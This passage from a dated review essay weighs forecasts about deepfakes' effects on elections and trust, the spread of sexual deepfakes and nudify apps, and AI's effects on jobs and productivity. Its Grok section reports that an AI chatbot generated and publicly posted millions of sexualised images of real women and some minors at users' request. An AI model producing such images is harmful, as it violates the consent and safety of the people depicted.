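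Conversation may be more persuasive than video. Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* in December 2025 that talking to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of typical video advertisements in earlier elections. The chatbot persuaded mainly by offering facts and arguments, some of them false. This weakens the sceptics' doubts about tailored messages but not their point about access to voters, because the participants were paid to take part. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Campaigns may try to reach the others directly. A Republican operative told Axios in April that AI agents would eventually phone voters to persuade them.

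### Experiments on trust

The evidence that political deepfakes reduce trust is somewhat stronger than the evidence that they deceive people. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 British people a deepfake of Barack Obama, in some cases without the ending that reveals it is fake. Few believed that Obama had said the words, but many were unsure, and these people trusted news on social media less. The study used only one short video, and because the researchers measured trust immediately afterward, it cannot show whether the doubt lasts.

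Warnings about deepfakes can also make people distrust real videos. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow told some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warning did not make them better at identifying fakes, but it did make them more likely to reject real videos. Chesney and Citron had predicted a similar perverse effect, and the finding applies to their own article as well as to other warnings about deepfakes.

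Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the liar's dividend in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals, and some then saw the politician dismiss the story as misinformation. The denial won back support when the report was in writing but not when it was on video, the case Chesney and Citron feared most. So people in the early 2020s still treated a recording as strong evidence, though this too could change as fakes improve.

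In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely said that a photograph of a large crowd waiting for Kamala Harris at an airport in Detroit was made with AI, though thousands of people had been there. In Gabon, rumours that a video of the ailing president was a deepfake preceded an attempted coup in January 2019. Later examinations found no good evidence that the video was fake. The rumours may have done harm without any deepfake existing, though the soldiers involved had other grievances against the president.

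Ridout expects a similar effect on American voters, some of whom may decide "I'm not going to believe anything". Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reported the same worry from other experts in September. Long-term surveys don't yet show whether they are right. The share of Americans who told Gallup that they trusted the mass media fell from 72% in 1976 to 32% in 2016, before deepfakes existed, and was 28% in 2025. Most of the fall therefore has other causes, and nobody has measured how much, if any, is due to AI.

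### Wrong, early or untested

| Forecast | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fakes will overwhelm the 2024 elections | Wrong |
| 90% of online content may be synthetic by 2026 | Probably too high |
| Fakes of candidates will become common in campaigns | Early, true in the US by 2026 |
| A late fake will swing an election | No confirmed case |
| More AI content will have little effect on voters (the sceptics) | Consistent with the evidence, but not tested on the 2026 advertisements |
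| Fakes will wear down trust in real evidence | Found in short experiments, untested over years |
| Politicians will escape by calling real video fake | Tried, and unsuccessful in the one large test |

Europol's estimate that as much as 90% of online content may be AI-generated is hard to judge because nobody has measured all online content, and the words "as much as" and "may" are consistent with almost any result. The closest measurement is Graphite's estimate that about half of new articles were AI-generated in late 2024, well short of 90%.

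Forecasters who expected trouble from political deepfakes in 2024 were one election cycle too early. They made a larger error about who would use them. They focused on impostors, but the biggest spenders were party committees and their allies, who could buy television time and did not need to hide.

The sceptics missed this too. They argued that a false story struggles to find an audience because people have to choose to read it or a friend has to pass it on. But advertisers buy their audience, so people watching a football game in Ohio or Texas saw political advertisements whether or not they sought out misinformation. The sceptics' remaining argument about these advertisements is that political advertising of every kind changes few minds. The evidence for this is strong for presidential elections and weaker for minor offices.

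## Sexual deepfakes

By July 2018, when Chesney and Citron circulated their warning about fake videos and elections, people had been using the same software for eight months to make pornography of women without their consent. Forecasters could already see this harm, so they only had to judge how far it would spread, whom it would affect and how easy the pornography would become to make.

### The Reddit forum

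The Reddit user who gave deepfakes their name opened a forum for face-swapped celebrity pornography on 2 November 2017. The software trained on hundreds of pictures of two people, a performer and a celebrity. One part learned to reduce any face to a compact code for its pose, expression and lighting, and two other parts each learned to rebuild one person's face from that code. To swap the faces, the program passed the performer's codes to the part that had learned the celebrity's face, which drew the celebrity with the performer's expressions.

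That December, the journalist Samantha Cole warned in *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We’re All F**ked* (2017) that believable fakes would soon be "trivially easy" to make. By mid-January, forum members had released FakeApp, a version for people who could not program, according to Vice. The forum had more than 15,000 subscribers, according to The Week's *AI-generated fake celebrity porn takes over Reddit*, and some members were sharing fakes of high-school girlfriends and other private citizens. Reddit closed it on 7 February 2018. The oldest large website devoted to deepfake pornography dates from the same month.

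### Deeptrace's count

Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake-detection software, made the first systematic count of deepfake videos. Its report, *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), found 14,678 online in June and July 2019, up from 7,964 in December 2018. Of the 2019 videos, 96% were pornographic, and all of the pornographic ones depicted women. Most were on specialist websites, and videos on the four largest of those sites had received 134 million views.

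The researchers found the specialist sites through Google and through links on deepfake forums. They also searched the ten most popular pornography sites for the word "deepfake". For other videos, they relied mainly on YouTube channels that published little except deepfakes. This method would miss a political fake on an ordinary channel, since nobody trying to deceive voters would label the video a deepfake. It would also miss pornographic videos in private chats, and it did not count still images.

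The main finding holds despite these gaps. Deeptrace found only 622 videos that were not pornographic, and would have had to miss more than 13,000 others for pornography to fall to half the total. The finding about who appeared in the videos is weaker. Ajder and colleagues reported that 99% of the women worked in entertainment. But they identified people by looking up names from video titles in Wikidata, a public database that mostly lists well-known people and would rarely have included a classmate or former girlfriend.

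### Where the attention went

The main hearings and policy reports of 2018 to 2020 leaned towards politics and security, though nobody seems to have counted how they divided their attention. None of the 19 scenarios in the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI is about sexual images. Even Deeptrace's report gave three pages to pornography and six to politics and cybersecurity. Its two main political cases were the video of Gabon's president and a sex tape said to show a Malaysian minister, and experts found no sign of manipulation in either. DW's news story about Deeptrace's count, *'Deepfake' technology sees dramatic rise* (2019), still led with "real-world political crises".

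In June 2019 the US House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on deepfakes, and its chairman, Adam Schiff, opened with the danger to the 2020 presidential election. That December Congress set up a prize for detection software and ordered the intelligence agencies to report on foreign governments' use of deepfakes, but it passed nothing on sexual deepfakes.

State legislatures took a more balanced approach than the intelligence committee, which could hardly be expected to focus on pornography. In 2019 Texas and California passed laws on election deepfakes, while Virginia and California passed laws on sexual ones. In a 2020 study of news articles, Chandell Gosse and Jacquelyn Burkell found that journalists described four problems: easy production, false beliefs, damage to politics, and sexual images made without consent. The press thus treated sexual abuse as one problem among several, although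 it made up nearly all the known cases.

The people who treated sexual abuse as the main concern were mostly journalists, legal scholars and victims. Cole wrote about it repeatedly in 2018, and Drew Harwell of *The Washington Post* reported that December on fakes used to harass ordinary women. Citron told Deeptrace that the videos made it hard for women to stay online, keep a job or feel safe. Noelle Martin, an Australian who as a student had found her face in pornographic images, campaigned for a 2017 law in New South Wales that covered altered pictures. In the United States, the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a victims' organisation, pressed for similar laws.

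Citron also testified at the 2019 hearing, where she described the case of Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist and critic of the government. In April 2018 a fake pornographic video of Ayyub spread across Indian social media, and she later wrote that it had made her censor herself. Forecasters who treated pornographic and political deepfakes as separate problems would have missed how effectively pornographic ones could serve political ends.

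### Nudify apps, schools and children

A nudify app turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. DeepNude, launched in June 2019, did this in 30 seconds from one photograph and charged $50 to remove a large watermark. It worked only on women because its makers had trained it only on pictures of women. A critical article by Cole brought so many visitors that the site crashed within a day, and the makers withdrew the app, saying the world was "not ready" for it. Other people kept distributing copies, and the makers sold the business for $30,000.

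In October 2020 Deeptrace, by then renamed Sensity, described a nudify program on Telegram whose users had publicly shared fake nudes of about 105,000 women. It estimated that 70% of the targets were private individuals. The market has since grown much larger. According to the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, the ten leading nudify websites had more than 38 million visits in October 2026 (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, 2026).

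Schoolchildren became both victims and offenders. In 2023 boys in Almendralejo, Spain, made fake nudes of more than 20 girls, some only 11, and a court later put 15 minors on probation. South Korean police caught 682 people for deepfake sex crimes in 2024, about 80% of them teenagers. The child-safety organisation Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 and reported in 2025 that 6% said somebody had made a deepfake nude of them. UNICEF reported in February 2026 that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries said this had happened to them in the previous year. Both figures leave out victims who didn't know about the images or were unwilling to report them in a survey.

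The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, identified 13 AI-made abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found existing abuse images in data it was collecting to train AI, so they do not measure how much new material people generated.

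### Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which in late 2025 also owned the social network X. X users discovered then that they could reply to somebody's photograph and ask Grok to undress the person, and Grok would post the result publicly. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In a *New York Times* investigation, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 4.4 million Grok images in the next nine days, up from about 312,000 in the nine days before.

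Several groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that Musk had once sued, examined a random sample. AI Forensics, a European research group, also examined a random sample for *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

| Estimate by | Images examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
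| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | 41% (1.8 million) |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | Anyone in minimal clothing | 53% |
| CCDH | 20,000 | Anyone in a sexual pose or revealing clothes, including swimwear | 65% (3 million) |

The researcher Genevieve Oh's estimate was 85%, according to TechSpot. The estimates differ partly because their definitions differ. CCDH also did not check the original photographs or whether the people in them had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Its 3 million must therefore include some pictures that users requested of themselves.

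CCDH extrapolated its estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images of children from 101 images in its sample, each representing about 230 posts. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes this as "at least" 23,000 pieces of child sexual abuse material, which is an overstatement because the figure is a midpoint and some pictures of children in swimwear may not meet the legal definition. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

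Even by the lowest estimate, Grok posted as many sexualised images of women every two hours as the total number of deepfake videos Deeptrace found in 2019. The comparison is imperfect because most of Grok's public images were stills of women in bikinis or underwear, while Deeptrace counted explicit videos. But women often saw Grok's altered versions of their photographs appear under their own posts.

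X limited the feature to paying users on 8 January, which sharply reduced the number of images. About a week later it blocked requests to put real people in revealing clothes. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit fakes were still on the platform.

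Several countries temporarily blocked Grok, and others opened investigations that have moved slowly. The British regulator Ofcom began one on 12 January and by October had narrowed it to illegal content without reaching any findings, according to that month's update of its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that British law also limits what Ofcom can do about chatbots that operate outside a social network. A European Union inquiry was unresolved in December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports to the EU assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

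Techdirt reported in July that police in the United States had arrested several people for making child abuse material with Grok, in some cases after X reported them, and that victims were suing xAI. Minnesota passed a law against nudification technology, and xAI sued to block it. Mike Masnick, writing on Techdirt, condemned nudify apps but thought the law was so broad that it was probably unconstitutional.

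The EU's own ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems sold for making sexual images of people without their consent, and systems released without reasonable safeguards against this use. The second category could include a general chatbot such as Grok. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. On the afternoon the ban took effect, nine of the ten leading nudify sites were still online in Europe. One day is too short to judge a ban, but the sites' operators had known since the spring that it was coming.

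### The Take It Down Act

Congress passed its first law against sexual deepfakes seven and a half years after the Reddit forum opened. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish real or AI-made intimate images of people without their consent. It also gave platforms a year to set up a way for victims to request removal. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove an image and copies of it within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this rule.

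The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites in the rule's first week, according to Newsroom America. Its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), published in September, gives instructions for victims whose requests a platform has ignored. The FTC does not appear to have fined or sued any platform under the rule so far. There is no way to know whether images now come down faster without figures on how many requests platforms receive and how quickly they respond.

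The rule also has limits that enforcement cannot fix. A victim has to find the image first, and strangers may save it before the 48 hours are up. The rule applies to sites where users post content, so it does not stop an app from making a fake nude that its user keeps or sends to friends. It also has no penalty for false complaints, which people could use to get lawful material removed. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative welcomed the new criminal offense but opposed the removal rule for this reason, and because it feared that the FTC would enforce the rule selectively.

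### What the early warnings got right

Cole correctly predicted that the tools would become easier to use. In 2019 one commercial service needed 250 photographs of the target and two days of processing, whereas Grok needed one photograph and a short text prompt. Harwell's reporting, which suggested that any woman could be a target, was a better guide than Deeptrace's figures on celebrities. Women and girls have remained the main victims. Deeptrace correctly predicted that the market would keep growing, but did not say by how much.

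Early warnings were weaker on who would make the images and who would supply the tools. Deeptrace's report does not mention children, as victims or as makers. It describes a trade run by hobbyists and small anonymous businesses, and hardly anyone predicted that a leading AI company would build the ability to make such images into a social network, or that its owner would joke about it. Many people also thought of deepfakes as a problem of deception, which led governments and technology companies to fund detection. Detection does little for a woman whose tormentors asked for the fake in public, because she is humiliated even though everyone knows the image is false.

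Earlier attention would not have prevented most homemade fakes, because the face-swapping code was free to copy from the start. Laws alone would not have been enough either. The Grok images appeared seven months after the Take It Down Act made publishing such images a crime, and EU rules already required X to assess its risks.

Companies that had something to lose did respond to pressure, but only after journalists or governments complained. Reddit closed its forum within two months of Cole's article, DeepNude's makers shut the app down within days, and X's first restriction cut the number of images after little more than a week. If lawmakers had taken the 2019 count seriously, they could have required safeguards before release and barred app stores, search engines and payment firms from serving nudify businesses. These measures would probably have kept the tools away from many of the schoolchildren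 who later used them. Election deepfakes still deserved some attention in 2019, since a rare event can do great damage, but Congress could have addressed them and also passed a law on sexual images.

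## Generative AI, jobs and economic growth

Forecasts of AI's effects on jobs and the economy often include figures, unlike most warnings about deepfakes. Four are still widely quoted: a 2013 estimate that 47% of American jobs were at risk, a 2016 prediction about radiologists, and two very different estimates of economic gains, made in 2023 and 2024.

### Forty-seven per cent

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, asked which occupations computers could take over completely. With machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations they felt sure about as automatable or not. They then took nine scores for each occupation from a US government database, measuring things that machines found difficult, such as finger dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others. They trained a statistical model on the scores and labels, and used it to estimate a probability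 of automation for all 702 occupations. Those above 70% formed the high-risk group, which employed 47% of American workers.

Frey and Osborne estimated in 2013 that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation and could be automated "perhaps over the next decade or two", that is, by some time between 2023 and 2033. They wrote that they were not estimating how many jobs would disappear, because that would depend on wages, regulation and public acceptance. Many readers ignored this qualification and treated the 47% as a forecast of mass unemployment. That forecast would have been wrong, since American payrolls grew from about 136 million people in 2013 to more than 155 million in 2025. Testing the figure as an estimate of what machines could do requires checking each occupation.

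| Occupation | Probability of automation (2013) |
|---|---|
| Heavy-truck drivers | 79% |
| Computer programmers | 48% |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% |
| Graphic designers | 8.2% |
| Mathematicians | 4.7% |
| Fine artists, including illustrators | 4.2% |
| Developers of software applications | 4.2% |
| Writers and authors | 3.8% |

Frey and Osborne said that truck driving would soon be automated. The number of heavy-truck drivers employed by American companies rose from about 1.6 million in 2013 to more than 2 million in 2023. Driverless trucks began regular commercial service only in 2025, on a few routes in Texas.

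Their predictions about creative work have held up less well. In their model, originality and skill in the fine arts made a job harder to automate. Osborne later presented estimates that 87% of creative jobs in Britain were at low risk and none at high risk. Within a decade, programs could produce saleable illustrations and advertising copy in seconds. Frey and Osborne can still say that their probabilities referred to full automation, and that no occupation in the table has been fully automated. But they also expected computers to threaten mainly low-paid work that needs little education, whereas chatbots are most useful for the kind of office work that graduates do.

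### Stop training radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *Fortune* that he thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most. Both deadlines have now passed. Hinton was extrapolating from the success of neural networks at recognising images.

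Hinton was largely right about the technology. Knowable Magazine concluded that radiologists now work alongside software that matches or exceeds their performance. But the number of radiologists has kept growing. According to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*, the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 radiologists nine years after Hinton's remark, 55% more than in 2016. The Mayo Clinic may not be typical, but radiologists' average pay of $571,000 in 2025 also suggests that American hospitals were competing for them.

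Hinton's mistake was to infer from AI's ability to read scans that radiologists would lose their jobs. If software cuts the time needed to read a scan by 30%, each radiologist can read about 43% more scans. Hospitals then need fewer radiologists only if the number of scans ordered grows by less than 43%. Radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for the diagnosis. The Decoder reports that Hinton has since admitted to focusing too narrowly on image analysis. He still thinks he was right about the direction, with AI making radiologists more efficient and accurate.

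The economist Joshua Gans, who was present when Hinton made his prediction in 2016, separates it from the advice to stop training radiologists, which would have been harmful even if AI had arrived only slightly late. American radiologists train for at least five years after medical school, so hospitals that had followed the advice would have begun running short of new radiologists around 2021.

People in medicine still disagree about whether AI will replace radiologists. The head of New York City's public hospitals suggested this year that AI could replace a great many of them once regulators allow it. Hu (2026), a radiology resident who has also worked as an AI engineer, replied that doctors would remain pivotal for another 10 to 20 years. Both have an interest in the answer, because the hospitals pay radiologists' salaries and Hu will soon be a radiologist.

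### Seven per cent or less than one

In March 2023 Hatzius, Briggs and Kodnani, economists at the bank Goldman Sachs, estimated that generative AI could "eventually" raise annual world output by 7% and add just under 1.5 percentage points a year to growth in American labour productivity (output per hour of work) for ten years. They reached these figures by estimating which tasks in each occupation AI could do and how many workers would be freed for other work. According to RTTNews' *Generative AI Could Impact 300 Mln Jobs*, they also estimated that AI could automate 18% of work worldwide and replace 7% of American jobs.

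The forecast has no deadline, because the ten years start only after "widespread adoption". Hatzius and colleagues also warned that the effect could be much smaller or larger. Goldman Sachs economists later made a forecast with dates, which is easier to check. They expected AI to have a measurable effect on American output from 2027 and to add 0.4 percentage points to growth by 2034.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, reached a far lower figure in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He used Hulten's theorem, which states that when one activity becomes cheaper, productivity in the whole economy rises by roughly the cost saving multiplied by that activity's share of the economy. If bread makes up 2% of the economy and bakers cut their costs by 10%, the economy gains about 0.2%. Acemoglu applied this rule to all the tasks that AI might affect:

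1. AI can help with tasks that make up 19.9% of the economy.
2. Companies will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of the economy.
3. AI saves 27% of the labour cost of each task. Labour is 57% of the total cost, so the total saving is about 15%.
4. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives a gain of about 0.7% over ten years.

Acemoglu first estimated the gain in total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and equipment. He then lowered the estimate to about 0.55% because the early experiments had tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn. Including the effect of extra investment, he expected AI to raise total output by 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years.

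The result is proportional to each input. The table keeps Acemoglu's figures for the share of exposed tasks and labour's share of costs, and changes the other two inputs.

| Exposed tasks that companies automate | Labour cost saved per task | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (Acemoglu) | 27% (Acemoglu) | 0.7% |
| 46% | 27% | 1.4% |
| 100% | 27% | 3.1% |
| 23% | 64% | 1.7% |
| 100% | 64% | 7.2% |

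Using Acemoglu's method, one can get a figure as high as the 7% that Goldman Sachs forecast for the world by assuming that companies will use AI wherever it can help and that it will save nearly two-thirds of the labour.

The 64% comes from newer experiments. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) tested AI on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, and projected that better models would raise productivity on such tasks by 175.1%, compared with Acemoglu's 27%. It multiplied this by 19.9% and 57% to get a gain of about 20%. That figure is too high because it ignores which tasks are profitable to automate and treats a rise in productivity as a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100%. A worker whose productivity rises by 175% needs about 36% of the original time for each task, so the saving is 64%.

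Acemoglu's inputs also look dated. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, where a company may have to install cameras and build a custom system, whereas asking a chatbot to draft a letter costs almost nothing. The 27% was an average from early experiments with call-centre workers and writers, which predate AI agents that can carry out long tasks. Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes, and the formula leaves out new products and faster scientific research. Acemoglu considered both but expected little from them within ten years. He added that some new uses of AI, such as manipulating people online, could raise measured output while leaving people worse off.

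### Missing office jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, summarise its main finding, which is that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if employment had kept growing at its 2005–19 rate. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

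Companies are mostly hiring fewer people rather than laying them off. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of advertised vacancies in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021. The share barely changed in the economy as a whole. This is the best evidence in the report that AI plays some part, because a general slowdown would have affected both.

The 1.5 million figure is weaker evidence, since nobody knows how many office jobs there would have been without AI. If white-collar employment would have grown 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 than before even without AI, nearly half the gap would disappear. The institute's researchers also name higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as possible causes.

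The timing supports those other explanations for the early losses. According to the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026), finance, information and business services have been losing jobs since late 2022, when ChatGPT had just appeared and few companies could have reorganised around it. Output in these industries has continued to grow, which is consistent with AI replacing workers but also with companies having hired too many people in 2021. Even if AI caused the entire gap of 1.5 million jobs, that is about 1% of American jobs, well below the 7% that Hatzius and colleagues thought AI could replace.

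### Translators and illustrators

The effects on freelance creative workers appeared sooner and are easier to connect with AI. Online marketplaces record every job and payment, so economists can compare work that AI does well with work that it doesn't. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that after ChatGPT's release, Upwork freelancers in the most affected occupations, such as copy-editing, won 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less. On another large platform, Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found that advertised jobs in writing and coding fell by 21% relative to manual work within eight months of ChatGPT's release, and those in image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived.

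Surveys give larger figures but are less reliable. In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 36% of translators and 26% of illustrators said they had already lost work because of generative AI, and 43% of translators and 37% of illustrators said their income had fallen. Only about 800 of the union's 12,500 members answered, and those who had lost work had more reason to reply.

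American wage statistics seem to contradict this. The median pay of interpreters and translators rose from about $53,600 in 2022 to about $59,400 in 2024, faster than prices. But these statistics leave out the self-employed, who do much of the written translation, and include interpreters in hospitals and courts, whose work AI has affected less.

In 2025, Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared American regions with different levels of Google Translate use and estimated that machine translation had prevented the creation of about 28,000 translators' jobs between 2010 and 2023. The effect therefore began years before chatbots, while translators' employment was still growing. The 38% chance of automation that Frey and Osborne gave translators in 2013 was a better guide than the 4.2% they gave illustrators.

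Competition also comes from the volume of new work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) cites two studies of this effect. Reimers and Waldfogel found that language models tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality declined. Goldberg and Lam found that AI pictures greatly increased the supply on a stock image website and crowded out established contributors. The wider choice may have benefited buyers, but not the illustrators who lost sales.

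### Programmers write more and release a little more

The benefits of AI should be visible first in programming, because programmers adopted it early and every change they make is recorded. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The tools' effects shrank at each step from writing code to releasing a finished program.

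| What the developers produced | Increase with all AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | about 17-fold |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to "weak links", the steps that still need people, such as deciding what to build, reviewing the changes and launching the product. If writing code is 40% of the work on a program and AI makes it instant, the other 60% remains, so a team can finish at most 67% more programs.

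A count of new applications in four online stores shows that more have appeared since mid-2025, but the total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any of the stores. Many of the additional applications may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and they leave out software that companies write for themselves.

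Forecasts depend heavily on the stage at which researchers measure productivity. If programming were typical of all the affected tasks, a 180% rise in commits would mean a 64% labour saving and a gain of about 1.7% for the economy under Acemoglu's formula. The 30% rise in releases would mean a 23% saving and a gain of about 0.6%, slightly less than Acemoglu's own estimate.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a single software company whose chief technology officer asked in June 2025 for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues merge once they approve it. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. It compares each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracts the change over the same months among developers whose use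 of AI had not changed.

The company reached its target of doubling output in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept rising as they gained experience. With strict controls for other changes at the company, AI use accounted for an increase of about 50%, half of the doubling. Working more days explained at most a fifth of the gain, and the added pull requests were larger than before. The gains were largest in newer projects and very small in the oldest code.

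The added work fell on reviewers, who each handled about twice as many pull requests. Automated review overtook human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes the company later had to undo stayed flat, which is reassuring, though some faults take longer than a few months to appear. He and colleagues regard the result as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was keen on AI and did not limit spending on coding tools. Developers also chose when to start using AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

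### The productivity figures

Since late 2023, output per hour in American businesses has grown by roughly 2% to 3% a year, up from about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. The average since 1947 is a little over 2%, so recent growth looks fast only compared with the weak period before the pandemic. If AI had caused the whole increase, its effect would have exceeded Acemoglu's ten-year estimate within two years. But companies were also recovering from the pandemic, and output per hour rises when they buy more equipment, even if they don't use it more efficiently.

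The lack of a clear jump is also weak evidence against Hatzius and colleagues, because new technologies often take a long time to affect productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth did not speed up until about 1995. Research has found that computers raised productivity when companies also reorganised their work and trained their staff. That takes time, and the hours employees spend on it count as a cost before the benefit arrives. If a company that was eager to use AI needed ten months to double one measure of output, a hospital or a government department will probably need years.

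Output statistics also leave out much of the value of free services. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, who had helped to value search engines through surveys, used the same method to estimate that generative AI was worth $97 billion to its American users in 2024 beyond what they paid. That is about 0.3% of the country's output, nearly half the productivity gain Acemoglu expected over ten years, though it measures a different kind of benefit. Survey answers about hypothetical or small payments give only a rough estimate of value, and output statistics also leave out burdens such as the time teachers spend checking whether students wrote their own essays.

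### Exposure, direction, size and timing

Forecasters have become much better at identifying exposed occupations. In March 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania placed translators, writers and mathematicians among the most exposed workers. Acemoglu took his 19.9% figure from their work. Eloundou's list fits the later evidence on freelancers and programmers far better than Frey and Osborne's 2013 list, partly because her team could study GPT-4 and Frey and Osborne had no comparable technology to examine.

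Experts have so far correctly predicted the direction of AI's effect on productivity in radiology and programming, where it helps people do more. Their predictions about jobs have varied in accuracy. Hinton was wrong about radiologists, while writers and illustrators, whom Frey and Osborne thought fairly safe, are losing work.

The size of the effect on economic growth is still uncertain. Acemoglu's 0.7% estimate now looks too low, since AI has become cheaper and more capable than he assumed. But the gap between code written and software released supports his general point that large savings on single tasks lead to smaller gains across the whole economy. No measurement so far confirms the forecast of a 7% rise in world output.

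Timing was the weakest part of these predictions. Hinton's deadline passed with more radiologists at work than before, truck drivers are still working, and predictions that something will happen "eventually" have no date to check. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) are more specific in *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report from September. They estimate that about 11 million American workers (range 6 to 16 million) may need to change occupation in the next decade, though they think the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces. They expect more than 70% of the declining jobs to be in the lower-paid two-fifths of the workforce, mainly in office support, retail and transport. Frey and Osborne named much the same groups in 2013.

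## How large sets of technology forecasts have scored

Strauss's "too cheap to meter" and Hinton's advice about radiologists are famous because they were wrong, but a defender of expert forecasting could quote Bell's letter on the telephone network or Franck and colleagues on the arms race. A fairer test is to score every forecast in a set by the same rule and report the total, as Pool tried to do for the telephone. Several researchers have done this for sets that span many technologies, and others for AI.

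### Devices and their effects

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in that period with what later happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions of a technology's effects on society were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself.

Predicting a technology's social impact requires being right about both the technology and its effects. Someone who predicted in 1910 that transatlantic passenger flights would make the countries at each end friendlier needed engineers and investors to succeed, and also had to be right about politics.

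Most later studies don't score predictions about a technology's effects, so they can't easily confirm Wise's finding. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, scored only whether a weapon or sensor existed. They argue that impact depends not only on the state of a technology but also on market conditions and, for weapons, on whether a war breaks out. Scoring only existence makes the grading more reliable, but it excludes most of what a forecast of social impact is about.

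*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes a scoring that included some predictions about technology's effects. At Karnofsky's request, Arb Research, a small consultancy, graded predictions from the non-fiction of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. It sorted the predictions into those about technology alone, technology and the economy, and technology and culture. Karnofsky gives a separate score for the first group but not for culture, which he considered the least relevant to whether people can foresee advanced AI.

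### Why hit rates run from 14% to 80%

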